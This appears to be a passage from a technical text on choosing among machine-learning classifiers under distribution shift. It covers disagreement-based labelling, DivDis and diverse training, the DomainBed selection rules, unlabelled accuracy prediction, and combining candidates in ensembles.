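Suppose two classifiers for a two-class problem have error rates of 10% and 15% on the target and disagree on 10% of cases. Only labels for the cases where they disagree help to rank them. Exactly one classifier is right in each of these cases, and the better classifier is right in three quarters of them. An engineer who labels nine of these cases and keeps the classifier that is right more often will choose correctly with 95% probability. Reaching the same reliability with randomly chosen cases takes a little over 100 labels.

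In general, let $\Delta$ be the gap between the error rates and $d$ the share of cases on which the classifiers disagree. Over $n$ random cases, the difference between their numbers of errors has mean $n\Delta$ and variance $n(d-\Delta^2)$. By the normal approximation, a 95% chance of ranking them correctly requires

$$n\approx 2.7\,\frac{d-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

| Gap in error rate | Share of disagreements | Labels needed, disagreements only | Labels needed, random cases |
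|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 20 points | 40% | 9 | about 25 |
| 5 points | 10% | 9 | about 105 |
| 1 point | 10% | about 270 | about 2,700 |

A few labels are therefore enough to avoid a disastrous candidate but not to find the best of several good ones. Estimating the chosen classifier's accuracy also requires labels on a random sample of target data, not just on examples where the candidates disagree.

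The labels have to come from the target itself. In the tumour experiments of *Predicting is not Understanding*, the best model at one new hospital was typically not the best at another. Accuracy on a labelled sample of 1% of the images from the final test hospital, fewer than 1,000 images, had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the rest.

### Training candidates to disagree

Labels can only pick from the candidates at hand, and repeated training may not produce a good one. Lee and colleagues removed from Waterbirds every training image in which the bird and the background conflict, so that either one predicts the label perfectly. They trained two networks independently and used target labels to pick the better one, which reached only 36.0% accuracy on the worst group. Their own method, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), reached 82.4% with two candidates. It works as follows:

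1. Build one network with a shared body and two or more output layers, called heads.
2. Train every head to predict the labels of the training data.
3. At the same time, penalise statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on unlabelled target data.
4. Keep the share of each label among a head's target predictions close to an expected share, so that no head can become independent by always giving the same answer.
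5. Rank the target cases by how far apart the heads' predictions are, label the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

The penalty in the third step is the mutual information between two heads' predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big),$$

which is zero exactly when the predictions are independent. Lee and colleagues don't simply maximise disagreement, because a head that always contradicts another one relies on the same features.

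An expert's knowledge can sometimes replace the target labels in the last step. On the joined images of a digit and a vehicle described earlier, heat maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the labels refer to vehicles can then choose the right head.

On these joined images, ordinary training did no better than chance when the digit and the vehicle no longer matched. DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, and one label was enough to find the better head. This fits the first row of the table, since a digit classifier and a vehicle classifier disagree on half of such images. On the altered Waterbirds and a similarly altered CelebA, DivDis with four target labels beat last-layer retraining and another method, both of which used 128. Neither of those methods used the unlabelled target images, so the number of labels wasn't the only difference.

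On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. It did less well on the original CelebA, where the training data include some blond men. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0%, while another method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy.

### Several explanations of the same data

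*Predicting is not Understanding* trains several models at once and penalises the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, the directions in which changing the input changes each prediction fastest. For a linear model this gradient is the weight vector, so the pair $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ incurs no penalty. The pair $(3,-2)$ and $(0.4,\,0.6)$ also incurs none, so the penalty doesn't determine which candidates appear.

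In images, this penalty alone leads to models that each depend on a few isolated pixels. The method therefore adds a second penalty, which keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary. It learns these directions from unlabelled data, which should include inputs like those in the target. If the data contained only the training inputs of the two-feature example, the only direction of variation would be $(1,1)$. Every solution's gradient has the same component along that direction, so the second penalty would push all the models towards $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

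After training, the method fine-tunes each model on the parts of the input to which it responds most, then trains a new model on the parts that the best candidates use. In the main test, each input was a collage of four small pictures, and each picture perfectly predicted the training label. An ordinary network learned only one of the four, a handwritten digit. Its accuracy averaged 62.5% over four test sets, each with only one picture that still predicted the label. Eight models trained with both penalties, then fine-tuned and combined, reached 85.4%, almost the same accuracy as training on data from the test distributions gave. With the first penalty alone, 1,024 models reached only 71.9%.

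On Camelyon17, the method retrained only the last layer of an existing network and raised accuracy at the test hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%. The network had therefore already learned useful features that its original last layer didn't use well. Both results are for the candidate that scored best on the test labels, so they assume perfect selection.

### What later work found about diverse training

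The two-feature example shows a weakness of DivDis. Suppose the features are $\pm1$ and the labels are their signs. If half the target inputs have opposite features, a head that uses $x_1$ and a head that uses $x_2$ are independent, as DivDis requires. If all the target inputs have opposite features, each head's prediction determines the other's. Mutual information is then at its maximum, so the penalty steers training away from the pair of heads that an engineer needs.

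Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved a similar result for linear classifiers in two dimensions. They also studied another method, which trains a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled data. This method works best when the misleading feature always predicts the wrong label in that data. On the joined images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suited each method. An engineer without target labels can't measure this mix directly.

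The choice of network mattered too. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered the score by up to 20 points, and training up to five candidates instead of two didn't make up the difference. In one experiment, changing only the unlabelled data reversed the ranking of two architectures. A simple network scored 89.2% and a ResNet 56.7% with one unlabelled set, but with the other, the simple network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

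Disagreement alone can't guarantee that any candidate is good. For example, three models could predict $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ on two target cases whose correct labels are both 0. Any two agree on at most half the cases, but none gets more than half right. Benoit and colleagues prove that the same can happen with $2N-1$ models on $N$ cases. Diverse training works in practice because networks tend to find meaningful features, so it still relies on implicit bias.

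More recent methods relax the requirements on the unlabelled data. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train models that fit the training data but need to disagree on only some of the new inputs. Scimeca (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, replaces collected target data with images generated by a diffusion model. At certain stages of training, such a model can produce new combinations of features even when those features always occur together in its training images. This method performed about as well as methods that need extra data.

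Unlabelled target data can also define the set of distributions for worst-case training. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) does this with very few unlabelled examples and reports accuracy 38.9 points higher than ordinary training on Waterbirds and 49.5 points higher on CelebA. Unlabelled inputs can't determine which labelling rule is right, so some of the gain must come from other information, such as labelled training examples in which the misleading feature fails to predict the label.

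### Selection rules without target labels

Without target labels, the choice of candidate depends on an assumption about how the target relates to the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this assumption matters. Their test suite, DomainBed, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, each with several domains such as photographs and sketches. For every method and test domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose among the resulting models by three rules:

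- The first rule uses held-out data from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain resembles them.
- The second leaves out one training domain at a time and averages the accuracy on the domains left out. It assumes that the test domain comes from the same source of domains.
- The third, oracle selection, uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it shows what better selection could achieve.

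The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. The figures are percentage accuracies, with the rank among the nine methods in brackets. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour relates to the label differently in each domain.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
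|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 (3rd) | 66.0 (8th) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One domain left out | 63.8 (4th) | 62.9 (6th) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 (6th) | 69.2 (2nd) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM's rise from eighth place to second comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM has the lowest average of the nine methods, even under oracle selection. On Colored MNIST, some of the 20 settings produced models with about 70% accuracy, but neither of the rules that work without target labels selected them.

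No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and that the assumption behind each rule cannot be tested without target data.

Validation data from a distribution between the training and test distributions can help. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) used a validation environment with an intermediate level of misleading correlation. Selecting models on this environment beat selecting them on the training domains in almost all cases, much as perturbed validation data helped pessimistic selection. Building such an environment requires knowing which correlation is likely to fail.

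### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

An engineer with unlabelled target data can also estimate each candidate's accuracy from its predictions on that data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for doing this on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. It counted a method as effective if the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was above 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR images with artificial corruptions such as noise.

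On the three datasets with subgroup shift, only one predictor was effective on Waterbirds, one on CheXpert (a collection of chest X-rays), and none on CelebA. Several correlations were strongly negative, as low as −0.96, so in those cases the predictor ranked the models almost in reverse.

The design of the benchmark explains part of this. Each of these test sets consists of one subgroup with a single label, such as water birds on land. Some of the predictors compare the mix of predicted labels with the mix in the validation data. A perfect model predicts the same label for the whole subgroup, so its mix differs sharply from the validation mix and these predictors rate it poorly.

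Yu and colleagues tested the five predictors that don't need a mix of labels on single categories of another dataset, without strong misleading correlations. The five had an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the category. On the three subgroup datasets, only one of their 15 correlations exceeded 0.7. Testing on a single label therefore doesn't explain their failure, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the misleading correlations. Models trained on CelebA, for example, confidently classify blond men as not blond, so high confidence doesn't indicate high accuracy. The evidence here is more limited than elsewhere, with 30 models per dataset and only 180 test images for CelebA.

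Agreement between models is one of the better signals. For many shifts, the rate at which pairs of models agree on shifted data is linearly related to the rate at which they agree on ordinary data, and the line is close to the one that relates accuracy on the two kinds of data. An engineer can fit the agreement line without target labels and use it to estimate shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the resulting rank correlation was 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.97 on ObjectNet, but −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert.

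Agreement between models does not indicate accuracy when the models make the same mistake. Suppose three classifiers in the two-feature example use $x_2$ and a fourth uses $x_1$, the correct feature. On inputs with opposite features, the first three always agree with each other and never with the fourth, so ranking by agreement puts the only correct classifier last.

Disagreement is more informative. Wherever two models differ, at least one must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. The two ResNet-50 copies that disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet photographs must therefore have an average error rate of at least 25.5%. Their actual average is about 74%, so the bound can reveal a high error rate but is too loose to estimate it.

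### Combining candidates instead of choosing

Averaging the predictions of several models avoids having to choose among them. In the two-feature example, the average of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is the hedge, so averaging lowers the worst shifted error from 4 to 1. For squared loss and other convex losses, the loss of an average is at most the average of the members' losses, so it can't exceed the worst member's loss on any test distribution.

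Averaging does little to reduce errors that all the members share. In the earlier example of gradient descent from random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single run has a mean shifted error of 1.02. Averaging many runs lowers this to 1.00 by removing the part that varies with the seed. The remaining error comes from the implicit bias of training.

A majority vote can do worse than every classifier in it, which an average of predictions cannot do under a convex loss. Suppose three classifiers are all right on 40% of cases, and each pair is wrong together on a different 20% while the third is right. Each classifier has an error rate of 40%, but the majority is wrong on 60% of cases.

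Unequal weights can protect better against a stated kind of shift. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, weight the predictions of fixed models without any target data. Their theory assumes label shift, so only the proportions of the classes change. For a loss target $\tau$, they look for the weights $w$ with the smallest constant $\kappa$ that satisfies

$$R(w,q)\;\le\;\tau+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{for every mix of classes } q,$$

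where $R(w,q)$ is the ensemble's loss under $q$ and $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference mix. Unlike DRO over a KL neighbourhood, this requires no limit on the size of the shift. The engineer has to set $\tau$ instead, and in tests on movie reviews, a higher $\tau$ raised accuracy under severe shift but lowered it without shift.

Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models. Under the most severe shift, the test set contained only the class on which the models had done worst in validation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

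| Task | Equal weights | DRO weights | Robust satisficing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, five ratings | 25.1 | 32.5 | 36.3 |
| Questions, six types | 61.7 | 69.9 | 72.0 |

This is the kind of shift that the weights are designed to withstand. In a toxic-comment detection test with a different kind of shift, across demographic groups mentioned in the comments, worst-group accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 57.7% for DRO. The gains over the best single model are small, at 0.4 to 2.8 points of average accuracy across four tasks. Cetinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that models can fail together under shift, and weights can't correct an error that every model makes.

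With enough labelled target data, an engineer can fit a combination of the candidates directly to that data. Dong, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift*, collect the internal features of accessible models and the predictions of closed ones, then fit a simple regularised model that takes all of these as inputs. The candidates can include models from other domains, fine-tuned versions and models trained only on the target. If the combined model can reproduce each candidate, its best fit has a loss no higher than any candidate's on the labelled training sample. Dong and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee a lower loss on new data.

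In simulations with 3,000 labelled target examples for training, the combination's mean squared error was 8.8% to 89.4% lower than the best candidate's. The reduction was smallest when every model had all the features, and largest when the source and target models used entirely different features, so that no candidate had all the information.

The gains on real data were smaller. On paintings of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 68.17% for the best candidate to 69.55%. Dong and colleagues also combined models from four units to predict deaths in a cardiovascular intensive care unit. The area under the precision–recall curve, a common measure for rare outcomes, rose from 0.649 to 0.664, but the standard deviation between runs was about 0.03. The area under the ROC curve, another standard measure of ranking quality, fell from 0.962 to 0.945. The target unit had about 11,000 patient records,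 including roughly 430 deaths, which is far more labelled data than is needed to rule out a bad candidate.
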